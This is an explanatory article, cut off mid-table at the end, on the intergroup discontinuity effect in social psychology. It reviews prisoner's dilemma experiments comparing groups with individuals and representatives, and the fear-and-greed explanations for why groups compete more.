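# The intergroup discontinuity effect and the competitiveness of group representatives

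## The game, the comparison and where the idea came from

The discontinuity effect is the tendency of groups to compete with each other more than individuals do in the same game. Social psychologists, who also call it interindividual–intergroup discontinuity, have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with students who play for small sums of money. Chester Insko, who led much of this work, wrote in a grant summary that two people who meet face to face typically cooperate at high rates, while two groups typically compete at high rates, even though both groups would earn more by cooperating. *Beyond the Group Mind*, a review of 130 comparisons by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, found that groups generally compete more than individuals do.

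Researchers disagree about the reason. Some think that people in groups are more afraid of the other side and greedier towards it. Others point to a felt duty to favour one's own group, or argue that groups understand better what the game rewards. These explanations differ on whether one person who decides alone for a group already competes more than a person who decides for himself, and on whether the difference lasts when the same two sides meet repeatedly. Both questions matter wherever one party acts for many, such as a union negotiator, or an AI agent (a system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and acts on someone's behalf) that works for a firm or a household instead of a single user.

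### One game, two incentives

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game, in which each side has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. The two sides choose at the same time, and their combined choices determine what each earns. The table gives the payoffs, in points, that Cooper and Kagel (2022) used in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

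| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side cooperates** | 105 for own side, 105 for the other | 5 for own side, 175 for the other |
| **Own side competes** | 175 for own side, 5 for the other | 75 for own side, 75 for the other |

The competitive choice, which economists call defection, is simply the lower row. A side can pick it without any wish to win.

If one side cooperates, the other earns 105 by cooperating and 175 by competing. The difference, 175 − 105 = 70, is the greed incentive, the amount a side gains by taking advantage of a cooperative opponent. If one side competes, the other earns 5 by cooperating and 75 by competing. The difference, 75 − 5 = 70, is the fear incentive, the amount a side saves by not being exploited.

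Competing therefore earns a side 70 more points whatever the other side does, so guessing the opponent's choice does not help. But each competitive choice also lowers the other side's score by 100 points, from 105 to 5 or from 175 to 75. The dilemma is that when both sides compete, each gains 70 points and loses 100, finishing with 75 instead of the 105 it would have had if both had cooperated.

The two incentives are equal in this table. An experimenter could raise the 175 to 195, which would increase the greed incentive to 90 and leave the fear incentive at 70, to see whether groups and individuals react differently. With the current payoffs, a competitive choice alone does not show why a group made it. The group may have wanted the 175, feared getting the 5, or wanted to make sure it did not finish behind, since a side that competes never earns less than its opponent in that round.

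For this reason, some experimenters also ask people why they chose as they did. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015), an experiment at the University of Southampton, participants rated twenty possible reasons on a seven-point scale. These included earning as much as possible, earning more than the other person, not trusting the other person, and reasons for cooperating, such as wanting equal earnings. Such ratings help, but people give them after the fact and may prefer reasons that sound better.

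### How the standard experiment runs

Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues ran most of their experiments in a suite of rooms. Each individual or group had a "home" room that opened onto a central one.

A trial, or one play of the game, began in the home rooms, where the participants studied the payoff table. Group members could discuss it among themselves. The two sides then met in the central room to talk about what they might do. Individuals went themselves, while groups usually sent a representative, though in some experiments all the members went. Each side made its choice only after the visitors had returned to their home rooms, so promises made in the central room were not binding. In the group condition, the whole group made the choice. Someone wrote it on a form and took it back to the experimenter, who announced both decisions and handed out the money. Studies usually ran ten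 trials, but a few ran only one.

The individuals went through the same steps with the same table. They read, met the opponent, and went back to decide, but they had no one there to talk to.

In these experiments, each group sent a messenger to the central room to negotiate and report back, and the group then made the decision. The standard procedure does not include a representative whose own choice settles the outcome for everybody, so its results may not apply to leaders, delegates or agents.

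The procedure also changes two things at once, because a group both acts as a group and faces one. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* separated these using sets of three people, who played against what was supposedly another set of three. A majority vote bound both sets, only the participants' own set, only the opposing set, or neither. The experimenters concluded that the effect depends jointly on acting as a group and on interacting with one. A person who deals alone with a committee is therefore in a different position from one who deals with another person, even before we consider whom he represents.

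### Who decides for the group

The claim that groups compete more than individuals can describe three different arrangements, which writers often fail to distinguish. The members may decide jointly, as in the standard procedure, they may each decide alone and pool their earnings, or one representative may decide for all of them.

Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, compared five conditions that ranged from pooling earnings to deciding jointly. In each, two sets of three people played ten versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the first condition, the three members of a set sat in separate rooms, each played against one person from the other set, and they shared their earnings. In the second, they sat in the same room but could not talk. In the third, they had to discuss their separate choices with each other. In the fourth, they had to reach consensus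 on those choices, and in the fifth, the three dealt with the opposing three collectively.

Cooperation was about equally low in the two top conditions, and lower than in the three below them. Shared money, a shared room and even compulsory discussion did not produce as much competition as having to agree. Insko and colleagues inferred that a set of individuals needs a consensus rule to become a psychologically real group.

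That conclusion is a little too strong if it means that pooled earnings have no effect. The five conditions compared different kinds of groups, and members shared an interest in the result in all five. *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports two later experiments that compared three-person sets whose members did and did not share a common fate, and found more competition when they did. So a common stake seems to matter somewhat, and the need to agree adds to its effect.

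The Southampton experiment shows how thin the pooled-earnings arrangement can be. Each participant sat in a cubicle and dealt with one person in the cubicle opposite, over a video link, for a single trial: a minute to think, a minute to talk, a minute to decide. In the group condition the cubicles carried the labels A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and participants believed that the three people on their side would split their earnings equally. In the individual condition they expected to keep their own. The members of a "group" never conferred before choosing. (Everyone in fact went home with the same extra pound.)

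Experiments with representatives can do without an actual group. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, told students at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that a team from their university would face a team from the University of Amsterdam, with one representative playing for each. A rigged lottery gave every participant the role. The representative's earnings would determine the whole team's rewards, but there were no teammates to consult, and the opponent was a computer program. Pinter, Insko and colleagues, in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, compared group leaders with individuals and varied whether the leaders had to answer to their groups.

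These differences determine what an experiment can show about causes. When a group decides jointly, nearly all the suggested causes can operate at once. Members can urge one another on, hide behind one another, explain the payoff table to the rest, and feel they owe it to the group to earn more. A lone representative who never speaks to the group can't hide behind the others or learn from them, but still earns or loses money for them. If such a representative competes more than an individual does, discussion cannot be the reason. If the representative behaves just like an individual, groups are probably competitive because of something that happens when members decide together.

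### From the crowd mind to the payoff table

The suspicion that people behave worse in groups is much older than the experiments. In 1895 the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that a crowd gives its members a kind of collective mind, which he thought primitive and irrational. He wrote that crowds were too impulsive to respect social conventions consistently, but that they could also show great self-sacrifice and devotion.

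The psychologist William McDougall took up the theme in *The Group Mind* (1920), arguing that psychology cannot understand mental life by studying isolated individuals. He was more interested in organised groups, especially nations, than in mobs. He also thought that egoistic and altruistic tendencies constantly conflict in an isolated person but that the group spirit lets them work together, an idea later research would return to. Someone who takes more for the group serves both himself and his fellows, and need not feel selfish about it.

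Floyd Allport, who helped found experimental social psychology, thought the idea of a group mind was a mistake. In *The Group Fallacy in Relation to Social Science*, he defined the fallacy as explaining events by the group as a whole when the explanation lies in its individual members. He argued that saying a mob is violent because crowds are emotional and intolerant only redescribes mobs, and does not explain why one crowd loots grocery stores while another commits a lynching. McDougall had offered the university as an example of a mental structure that outlives any particular members. Allport replied that it still needs *some* members and exists only in their attitudes and consciousness.

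The sociologist Emory Bogardus replied that if there is a group fallacy, there is also an individual fallacy, because a person is partly made up of relationships to others. But Allport's view largely prevailed in psychology. Faye (2013), in a dissertation on Allport's career, describes how Allport banished the concept of the group from the field.

The moral claim survived outside psychology. In 1941 the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr called the group "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered and more ruthless" than the individual in pursuing its ends. He added that the tension between individual and group morality is clearest in the conscience of the responsible statesman. Such a statesman is a representative, a person with an ordinary conscience who has to choose for a country. Allport himself conceded in 1962 that even without the idea of a crowd mind, someone would still have to describe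 how behaviour in crowds differs.

The matrix game let researchers count that difference. In *Competition and cooperation between groups and between individuals*, an early experiment on which Insko also worked, McCallum, Harring and colleagues (1985) had either two individuals or two pairs of the same sex play ten trials of a prisoner's dilemma for money. The individuals cooperated more. In such a design, the experimenter keeps the game the same and changes who plays it. Explaining the result doesn't require a group mind, since any explanation can rest on the members' fears, wishes and beliefs, as Allport wanted.

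### A different finding about rivalry and cooperation

The discontinuity effect is easy to confuse with another well-known result, that rivalry with an outside group makes people cooperate more with their own group. Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef published a standard demonstration of this in 1994, using a game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma.

Two teams of three play. Each player receives 5 shekels and either keeps the money or contributes it to the team's effort. All players then receive a bonus that depends on how many more contributors their team has than the other team: 9 shekels when the numbers are equal, plus 3 for each contributor ahead or minus 3 for each one behind. A player who contributes gives up 5 shekels and gets back 3, losing 2. The two teammates gain 3 each, so the team as a whole gains 4, while the three opponents lose 3 each. If all six contribute, the efforts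 cancel and everyone ends with 9 shekels, compared with 14 if nobody contributes.

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared this game with single-group dilemmas that had the same payoff structure but no rival team. The players, 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, could not communicate. *Experimentvorstellung*, Dengler and Mahl's seminar slides on the experiment, gives average contribution scores of 5.47 with a rival team and 3.07 and 2.37 in two versions without one.

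Here the experimenters kept group size constant, varied whether the group had a rival, and measured what members did for their own side. A discontinuity experiment instead varies whether each side is a group or a single person, and measures how each side treats the other. "Cooperation" also means something different in the two designs. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, contributing is cooperative towards teammates but competitive towards the opposing team, so a player who keeps the money is being selfish towards teammates and peaceful towards the opposing team.

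In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein show that cooperation within teams can lead to either peace or conflict between them. Over 60 rounds, teams that could talk among themselves contributed 63 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for teams that could not. Yet in four of the ten sessions with discussion, both teams eventually stopped contributing and so made peace, while in three others they approached full contribution.

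Whether rivalry raises contributions is less settled than the 1994 result suggests. *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) reviewed three experiments that support the effect, one of them in a real-life setting. But in *Experimental study of repeated team-games* (Bornstein, Winter and Goren), where people played for 40 rounds, the rival team raised contributions only at first. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* (Jordan, Jordan and Rand, 2017) found that thresholds with no rival involved increased cooperation as effectively as competition between groups did. People may work harder for a group because it has a target to reach, whether or not it has a rival.

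## How large the difference is and when it appears

In 2003, Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons, which came from 48 experiments according to *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025), an average of nearly three per experiment. Besides the overall difference between groups and individuals, the reviewers examined which features of the experiments went with a larger or smaller difference.

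### How often each side competes

Takemura and Yuki's *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?* reports the rates of competitive choices in twelve American comparisons published between 1985 and 1998. On average, individuals competed 15 per cent of the time and groups 51 per cent. The gap ranged from 19 to 47 percentage points across the comparisons.

Competition rates varied more across experiments for groups (28 to 75 per cent) than for individuals (4 to 29 per cent). The highest individual rates all come from McCallum and colleagues' 1985 experiments, and a misunderstanding may have raised them. Takemura and Yuki mention that some players in those experiments wrongly believed that both sides would earn most by taking turns at the top payoff. Two people who alternate in this way are cooperating, but half their choices are scored as competitive.

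In Takemura and Yuki's payoff table, two groups earn 369 yen each if both cooperate and 246 each if both compete. If only one competes, it earns 492 and the other earns 123. Groups that take turns competing therefore average 307.5 yen, less than they would earn by always cooperating. A competitive choice always adds 123 yen to the chooser's earnings and takes 246 from the other side, so average earnings fall in a straight line as competition rises. At the average American rates of competition, individuals would lose 15 per cent of the 123 yen that mutual cooperation adds over mutual competition, and groups would lose 51 per cent.

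The sums of money are tiny. Takemura and Yuki divided the payoffs by three for individuals, so that each person could earn the same in either condition. Individuals competed 26 per cent of the time and groups 50 per cent. With these payoffs, individuals would earn about 112 yen per round and group members about 102 yen each, a difference of roughly eight US cents.

Reviewers usually convert such gaps into standard deviations so they can average experiments with different payoffs and scoring. The Japanese gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. But the conversion depends heavily on how many choices go into each score, so percentages are the safer guide for this subject. Takemura and Yuki averaged ten rounds of play by both sides, which smooths out individual whims. Wildschut and Insko scored a single choice per person, which can only be 0 or 1. In their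 equal-power condition, the gap was 26 percentage points, slightly wider than the Japanese 24, but only about 0.5 standard deviations.

### What widens or narrows the gap

Wildschut and colleagues identified four conditions, each of which was related to the size of the effect independently of the other three.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the opponent plays. In some experiments both sides choose freely, while in others the experimenter controls the opponent, who either always cooperates or reciprocates what the participant does. The reviewers found a smaller gap with reciprocating opponents than with free or cooperative ones. A side can take the top payoff every round by competing against an opponent who always cooperates. Exploiting an opponent who copies the previous move is not profitable, for groups or individuals. With the Japanese payoff table, a group would gain 123 yen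 by competing once, then lose 246 in the next round if it went back to cooperating.

The gap is also larger when group members make one decision together than when each decides separately. Wildschut (2001), in *Toward a reconciliation of diverging perspectives on interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, tested this directly, and Wildschut and Insko cite the result as agreeing with the review. In their own experiment, minimal joint decision-making was enough to produce a gap. They told students that they belonged to a group of around ten and that a majority vote would settle the group's choice. The students never conferred and nobody counted the votes, but those in "groups" still competed more. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, members shared their earnings but made no joint decision, and the gap was statistically clear only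 among those who expected to discuss their choices with their own side afterwards.

When members do confer, the discussion can push a group towards competing. The same article describes an experiment by Morgan and Tindale, who asked members of three-person groups for their private preferences before the group discussed the game and agreed on a choice. Groups competed in 91 per cent of cases when two members had wanted to. When two had wanted to cooperate, the group did so in only 48 per cent of cases, which means that the one member who wanted to compete won over the other two about half the time.

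A rough calculation suggests that this leaves most of the gap unexplained. Suppose each member independently has a 15 per cent chance of wanting to compete, the average rate for American individuals. About 61 per cent of groups would then be unanimous for cooperation, 33 per cent would have one member who wanted to compete, and 6 per cent would have two. If unanimous groups do as they wish and the others follow Morgan and Tindale's percentages, groups would compete about 22 per cent of the time, which is more than 15 per cent but far less than 51. The rest of the gap may arise because people already lean towards competing once they know they are in a group facing another group.

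The third condition is free communication. The reviewers found a larger gap between groups and individuals when participants could communicate freely. Two Southampton experiments suggest that this is partly because individuals compete less when they can talk. In the video-link experiment on accountability, individuals talked to their opponent for a minute before making a single choice, and they competed 14 to 17 per cent of the time. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, individuals with equal power also made a single choice but could not talk, and they competed 43 per cent of the time. The payoffs and some other details differed, so talking may not account for the whole difference. Still, conversation is probably a large part of why individuals competed so little in the classic experiments, and so it probably explains part of the discontinuity effect. Two strangers who can see each other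 and agree to cooperate usually do, while groups given the same chance cooperate less often.

Finally, the gap grows as the conflict of interest becomes more severe. One measure of severity is the correlation between the two sides' earnings across the four cells of a payoff table. At +1, what is good for one side is good for the other, and at −1, each side can gain only at the other's expense. The correlation is −0.8 in the Japanese table and −0.94 in Cooper and Kagel's. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, varied the degree of conflict and found that groups competed more as it increased, while individuals did not. The increase was larger for groups of women than for groups of men.

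### Bargaining at the two extremes

Schopler and colleagues argued that the effect should disappear when the conflict is total, even if it otherwise grows with conflict. The payoff table helps to explain why.

Let *g* be what a side gains by competing and *h* the harm this does to the other side. In the Japanese table, *g* is 123 yen and *h* is 246 yen. Each side earns *h* − *g* more when both cooperate than when both compete, here 123 yen. The correlation between their earnings is −2*gh*/(*g*² + *h*²). As *g* rises towards *h*, this correlation moves towards −1 and the benefit of mutual cooperation shrinks. When *g* equals *h*, the game is zero-sum, so one side can gain only at the other's expense and mutual cooperation has no benefit. Individuals then have as little reason to cooperate as groups do, so the gap between them should close because individuals start competing too.

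Integrative bargaining is at the opposite extreme, since the right agreement leaves both sides better off. A buyer may care mostly about the delivery date and a seller mostly about the price, so each can concede the point that matters less to it. Schopler and colleagues expected no discontinuity effect here either, because such an agreement is as good for two groups as for two individuals. They thought the effect arises in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides benefit from mutual cooperation but one side can get ahead of the other by competing.

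Identical payoffs are not enough to rule out a difference between groups and individuals, so the argument is incomplete. The two also face the same payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, yet they behave differently. The claim that the difference appears only when people have both something to gain from cooperating and some temptation not to is more convincing. When only one of these is present, the choice is easy, and groups and individuals have little reason to choose differently.

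Some results do not fit this boundary. The Southampton article on accountability notes that Loschelder and Trötschel found the effect in 2010 in a zero-sum negotiation over several issues. Wildschut and Insko also point to work by Luhan and colleagues on the dictator game, in which one side divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Groups kept a larger share than individuals did, even though whatever they kept came at the other side's expense.

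The negotiation result may be easier to reconcile with Schopler and colleagues' argument than the dictator result. Negotiators who divide a fixed sum have opposed interests over the division, but both can end up with nothing if they fail to agree. They therefore share an interest in reaching a deal, and the negotiation is not purely zero-sum. Players in a dictator game have no such shared interest. The simplest reading is that groups sometimes want more for themselves even when they cannot gain by cooperating, and that the prisoner's dilemma is a good place to observe this tendency but not the only one.

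Researchers have also begun to study cases between the extremes. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008) noted that most earlier work had used the prisoner's dilemma. They tested three other payoff tables, including Chicken, a game in which mutual competition is the worst result for both sides.

### When one side has more power

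In the standard game, both sides have the same payoffs and the same influence over each other, which is unusual outside a laboratory. Wildschut and Insko tested two unequal versions with 398 students at the University of Southampton. In one, the stronger side could change the weaker side's earnings by 40 points, while the weaker side could change the stronger side's by only 20. In the other, the two sides had equal influence over each other, but the stronger side could change its *own* earnings by 40 points, while the weaker side could change its own by only 20. The table shows the percentage of participants who competed.

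| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal power** | 43 | 69 |
| **Less control over the other side's earnings** | 65 | 68 |
| **More control over the other side's earnings** | 84 | 87 |
| **Less control over one's own earnings** | 54 | 74 |
| **More control over one's own earnings** | 74 | 75 |

Across all five conditions, 74 per cent of group members and 63 per cent of individuals competed. Powerful players competed more than weak ones, whether they acted for themselves or as part of a group.

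In the table, the discontinuity effect almost disappears in three of the four unequal conditions, but Wildschut and Insko do not attribute this to inequality. Each cell contains only about forty people, and a test of whether the gap was wider with equal power gave a p-value of 0.15, so the difference could be due to chance. They acknowledge that a small difference may exist that their experiment could not detect. Also, when 84 per cent of individuals already compete, groups cannot compete much more often. It would be reasonable to expect some discontinuity effect between unequal parties, but not to count on a large one when the stronger individuals are competing anyway.

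### Folded paper, Japan and daily life

The effect does not seem to depend on presenting the payoffs in a table, which groups might read differently from individuals. Schopler and colleagues instead had participants make origami products and trade them under rules that created the same kind of dilemma. The gap between groups and individuals did not differ significantly from the gap in an ordinary matrix game. However, origami trading is still a small game that experimenters designed for the purpose.

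Takemura and Yuki tested whether the effect depends on culture. Psychologists had long described Americans as individualistic and Japanese people as collectivistic, meaning more attached to their own groups and warier of outsiders. On that view, the discontinuity effect should be larger in Japan. Takemura and Yuki repeated a 1990 American experiment with 160 students at Hokkaido University. In each of ten rounds, participants had 20 seconds to study the payoffs, 15 seconds to talk to the other side and 20 seconds to decide. Groups had to reach a consensus, and all of them did.

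In the Japanese experiment, groups competed more than individuals in all ten rounds, and the gap did not change significantly as play went on. The gap was 24 percentage points, about half the 46 points in the original American experiment. It was smaller mainly because individuals competed 26 per cent of the time in Japan, compared with 5 per cent in the American experiment. Groups competed at almost the same rate in both, 50 per cent in Japan and 51 per cent in America.

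Takemura and Yuki suggest that Japanese participants trusted strangers less. They cite earlier research that found lower trust in strangers in Japan than in the United States, and an explanation that people in close-knit societies need such trust less because they deal mainly with people they know. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. They also could not test the difference between the countries statistically, because most of the American papers did not report standard deviations or effect sizes. The Japanese sample was mostly male, with 134 men and 26 women. The result is good evidence that the effect occurs in Japan and weaker evidence that it is smaller there. They also mention an earlier comparison that found no difference between American and Dutch participants.

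*Memory for and experience of differential competitive behavior of individuals and groups* (Pemberton, Insko and Schopler, 1996) provides evidence from ordinary life. In the first of its four experiments, people recalled dealings between groups and dealings between individuals, and rated the group dealings as more competitive. Pemberton and colleagues also used diaries, which, according to Takemura and Yuki's summary, showed that people meet competition more often in dealings between groups than between individuals.

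The diary studies cover interactions outside the laboratory, but they lack the identical incentives that make the laboratory comparison informative. Many meetings between groups, such as a football match or two firms bidding for one contract, are competitive by design, while many dealings between two people are between friends. People who expect groups to be competitive may also be more likely to remember the occasions that fit that expectation. The diaries show that people experience groups as more competitive, which affects what they come to expect, but they can't show that belonging to a group made anyone compete.

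### How far to trust the record

Much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Insko and his collaborators produced all twelve American comparisons that Takemura and Yuki collected, and four of the 2003 review's five authors have run experiments on the effect. Grantome, a database of research funding, lists the diary work, the origami experiments and an experiment on future interaction under a single American grant. Even the Japanese experiment was connected to this circle, since Takemura and Yuki thank Insko for advice on planning it and interpreting the results.

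A common procedure makes experiments easier to compare and doesn't make their findings wrong, but it also repeats any peculiarity of the procedure in each experiment. One such peculiarity may be the use of messengers. Most group members hear about the talks only second hand, which could cause some of the distrust between groups. Experiments without messengers help test this. Wildschut and Insko's groups competed more than individuals did, even though nobody on either side talked at all.

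Among other researchers, Lodewijkx and Rabbie ran the largest experiment in the 2003 review, and McGlynn and Harding (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, recruited 487 students to examine whether group size matters. But nearly all participants in this literature were students, and few were people who negotiate for a living. Wildschut and Insko's participants were mostly white British women aged about 19, and the accountability experiment used only women.

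Publication bias is harder to judge. Journals tend to prefer clear positive results, so experiments in which groups and individuals behaved alike may not have been published, and a review of published work would then overstate the gap. Groups competed more in all twelve American comparisons, which could reflect either a strong effect or selective publication. The size of the gaps favours the first explanation, because nine of the twelve are 35 points or more, and differences that large are hard to produce by selecting lucky results from experiments with no real effect. Selection could more easily have turned a moderate average into a large one, and this is difficult to check because the standard deviations are missing.

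Wildschut and Insko's experiment is easier to check because they published their data and analysis code. They did not preregister it (commit in advance to a design and analysis) because they ran it before psychologists commonly did so. Its overall gap of 11 points is much smaller than the older American average of 36. The experiment used a single choice with no communication and no real group discussion, which is close to the setting in which the 2003 review would predict a small effect, so the smaller gap is not by itself a sign that the older results were inflated. But the small gap does make the result fragile. The p-value was 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and if the true gap is 11 points, a repeat with another 398 students would fail to reach that threshold nearly half the time.

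## The view that groups are more fearful and greedier

Insko, Schopler and their colleagues explained the discontinuity effect by fear and greed. On their account, people expect groups to be competitive, so they protect themselves when they face one. Group members also find it easier to exploit an opponent, because the other members support them and outsiders can't tell who wanted what. Both motives lead to the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers working on this explanation have mostly tried to separate them.

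### How fear and greed would work

Fear of groups starts from the belief that they are more competitive and aggressive than individuals, which Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) describe as a naive intuition in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*. A player who cared only about points would compete against anybody, so this belief affects only people who would cooperate if they trusted the other side.

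For such people, the type of opponent matters. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, a side that cooperates earns 105 points if its opponent also cooperates and 5 if its opponent competes. If opponents competed at the average American rates, 15 per cent for individuals and 51 per cent for groups, a cooperative side would average 90 points against an individual and 54 against a group. Two sides that always compete earn 75 each, so cooperating would earn more than mutual competition against a typical individual but less against a typical group.

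Greed in a group may have several sources. Group members can assure one another that it is reasonable to take the top payoff at someone else's expense, since the choice enriches them all, whereas a person playing alone has nobody to offer that assurance. Insko and Schopler called this support for shared self-interest. Members can also avoid personal responsibility by attributing the choice to the group. Wildschut and Insko also suggest altruistic rationalisation, in which a member justifies a selfish choice as concern for the others in the group.

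If fear depends on whom one faces and greed on whom one belongs to, their effects should add up. An individual playing against a group has more to fear than usual but no group to encourage his greed, while a group playing against an individual has that encouragement but no added reason for fear. Both should compete more than individuals playing each other and less than groups playing each other. Mifune and colleagues report that earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments found this pattern.

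The explanation also fits the conditions that make the effect larger or smaller, and Wildschut and colleagues derived all four conditions in their 2003 review from it. A side gains little from greed when its opponent reciprocates. Making a decision jointly lets members support one another. A sharper conflict of interest raises what a side can gain by exploiting the other and what it can lose by being exploited. Communication helps individuals more than groups, because groups are less likely to believe a promise to cooperate and more likely to exploit one they do believe.

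The evidence fits the fear and greed explanation impressively well, but some of it also supports other explanations. Almost any explanation in which what happens inside the group matters would predict a larger gap when members decide together.

### A safe way out

In *Individual-group discontinuity as a function of fear and greed* (1990), Insko, Schopler and colleagues looked for fear and greed partly by recording what group members said to each other before choosing. Groups whose members talked more about distrust later cooperated less. This is better evidence than a questionnaire after the game, because the talk came before the choice. It still doesn't prove that distrust caused the competition, since a member who already wants the top payoff may bring up the other side's untrustworthiness because it makes a good argument for competing.

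They also used a version of the game with a third option, withdrawal, which gives a side a modest but safe payoff. For example, Cooper and Kagel's table could include a withdrawal option that earns both sides 90 points if either chooses it.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side cooperates** | 105 | 5 |
| **Own side competes** | 175 | 75 |
| **Own side withdraws** | 90 | 90 |

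A side that is sure its opponent will compete should now withdraw, because withdrawing earns 90 and competing earns only 75. In the ordinary game, the same side would have competed to protect itself. A side that is sure its opponent will cooperate still does best by competing, which earns 175. So a fearful side should withdraw when it can, while a greedy one should keep competing.

Schopler, Insko and colleagues reported such a test in 1993, in *Individual-Group Discontinuity: Further Evidence for Mediation by Fear and Greed*. When players could choose a single safe alternative, groups still competed significantly more than individuals, though the gap was smaller. This suggests that some of the competition in the ordinary game is defensive and the rest comes from greed. However, the remaining effect was only "descriptively smaller", according to the abstract, which is weaker evidence than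 a statistical test showing that the safe option reduced it.

Withdrawal is a less reliable way to separate fear from greed when a side is unsure what its opponent will do. Let *q* be the chance that an opponent who does not withdraw will cooperate. Competing then earns 75 + 100*q* on average, which is more than the 90 from withdrawing when *q* exceeds 0.15. A group that thinks its opponent will probably compete may still gamble on the small chance of 175. The experimenter would count this choice as greed, although the group also deeply distrusts its opponent. A higher payoff for withdrawing would reduce this problem, because the group would have to expect a higher chance of cooperation before it gambled.

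The same arithmetic shows that trust can do harm. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the advantage of competing over withdrawing grows from 35 points to 75. A trustworthy opponent is safer to cooperate with but also easier to exploit. Insko, Kirchner and colleagues called this the paradox of expected cooperation in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*. They varied how trustworthy the opponent appeared in a game with three choices. Trustworthiness affected how often both groups and individuals cooperated but had no significant effect on how often they competed.

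Since every player had to cooperate, compete or withdraw, the change in cooperation must have come mainly from withdrawal. This suggests that people who are afraid withdraw when they can do so safely, and that those who still compete do so largely for other reasons. Telling a group that its opponent is honest may therefore persuade members who wanted to stay out of the game to play, without changing the minds of those who wanted to exploit that opponent.

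### Support for the selfish choice

The 1993 experiments also tested shared self-interest directly. Schopler, Insko and their colleagues placed trained role-players in groups who consistently recommended either the cooperative or the competitive choice. The groups learned after every trial how the other side had responded, so members could tell whether it was leaving itself open to exploitation. The experimenters concluded that when the opponent is vulnerable, group members tend to support one another in pursuing their immediate self-interest.

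This is closer to a causal test than the recordings are, because the experimenters decided what the role-players would recommend. The result also depended on the opponent's behaviour, which suggests that people weren't simply doing what a confident member told them to do. But because the role-players were following instructions, the experiment can't show how often ordinary members would urge competition on their own.

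In Morgan and Tindale's groups, which had no role-players, a single member who wanted to compete often persuaded the other two. This is consistent with group members being easily swayed by arguments for the selfish choice, although such persuasion would explain only a small part of the gap between groups and individuals.

Talk isn't always necessary either, since Wildschut and Insko's group members competed more than individuals without ever conferring. Defenders can reply that someone who knows a selfish choice will benefit the other members may assume they would approve, even without hearing them say so. That is plausible, but shared self-interest then becomes something a participant imagines rather than something an experimenter can record, and it is hard to distinguish from a feeling that one owes the group a good result.

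### Hiding in the group

In a game between two groups, each side sees the other's choice but not which members argued for cooperation or exploitation, whereas an individual player knows who made the opponent's choice. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995), in *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, tested whether this anonymity contributes to the effect. Group members voted on their group's choice in a game with a withdrawal option, and the experimenters told some of them that the other group would learn how each member had voted. Those members made fewer competitive choices and more cooperative ones.

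The experimenters discussed several explanations for this result. Members who expected exposure may have been ashamed to exploit people who would know about it, or may have worried about an unpleasant encounter afterwards. They may also have thought that the other side, whose votes would be exposed too, had become more trustworthy. In that case, being identifiable would have reduced fear as well as greed.

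Whether being visible reduces competition depends on who is watching. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, 50 per cent of group members competed when they expected to discuss their decisions with their own side, compared with 26 per cent of those who expected to leave without meeting anyone. Yet hiding from the victim does seem to make exploitation easier. The two results are compatible if people adjust to whoever might disapprove of them. Group members should then show more restraint when only the opponent sees their vote, and may show less when only their teammates see it. Anonymity is therefore a poor general explanation for competition between groups.

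Schopler and colleagues also found that discussions between groups contained more statements of both distrust and greed than discussions between individuals. So people voiced both motives openly, even though they had good reason to sound cooperative.

### Attacking first when attack brings no gain

Another way to isolate fear is to remove the reward for exploitation. In the preemptive strike game that Mifune and colleagues used, each person starts with 500 yen and has a button that attacks the other side. If nobody presses it, everyone keeps the 500 yen. If someone does, the side that pressed first loses 100 yen per person and the other side loses 400 yen per person. If both press, only the faster attack counts. Each side does best when neither attacks, so there is nothing to gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

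Suppose a player thinks the other side will attack with probability *p*, and that two attackers are equally likely to be first. Holding back earns 500 − 400*p* yen on average, while attacking earns 400 − 150*p*. Attacking earns more only if *p* is above 0.4, so a player who wants money has to be fairly afraid of an attack before striking.

People are unlikely to attack out of spite, accepting a loss of 100 yen to make the opponent lose 400. Mifune and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi in which only one of 26 participants attacked an opponent who had no button to attack with. When both sides could attack, nearly half of the participants did.

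Mifune and colleagues had 399 students at Kochi University of Technology play the game once, alone or in groups of three, against either an individual or a group. Everyone rehearsed the possible outcomes, then had five minutes to decide. The groups spent that time talking in a soundproof cubicle. If people fear groups, both individuals and groups should have attacked more often when facing a group.

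The published test statistics correspond to the following numbers of attacks, with 50 individuals or groups in each condition.

| | Attacks out of 50 | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual facing an individual** | 21 | 42% |
| **Individual facing a group** | 17 | 34% |
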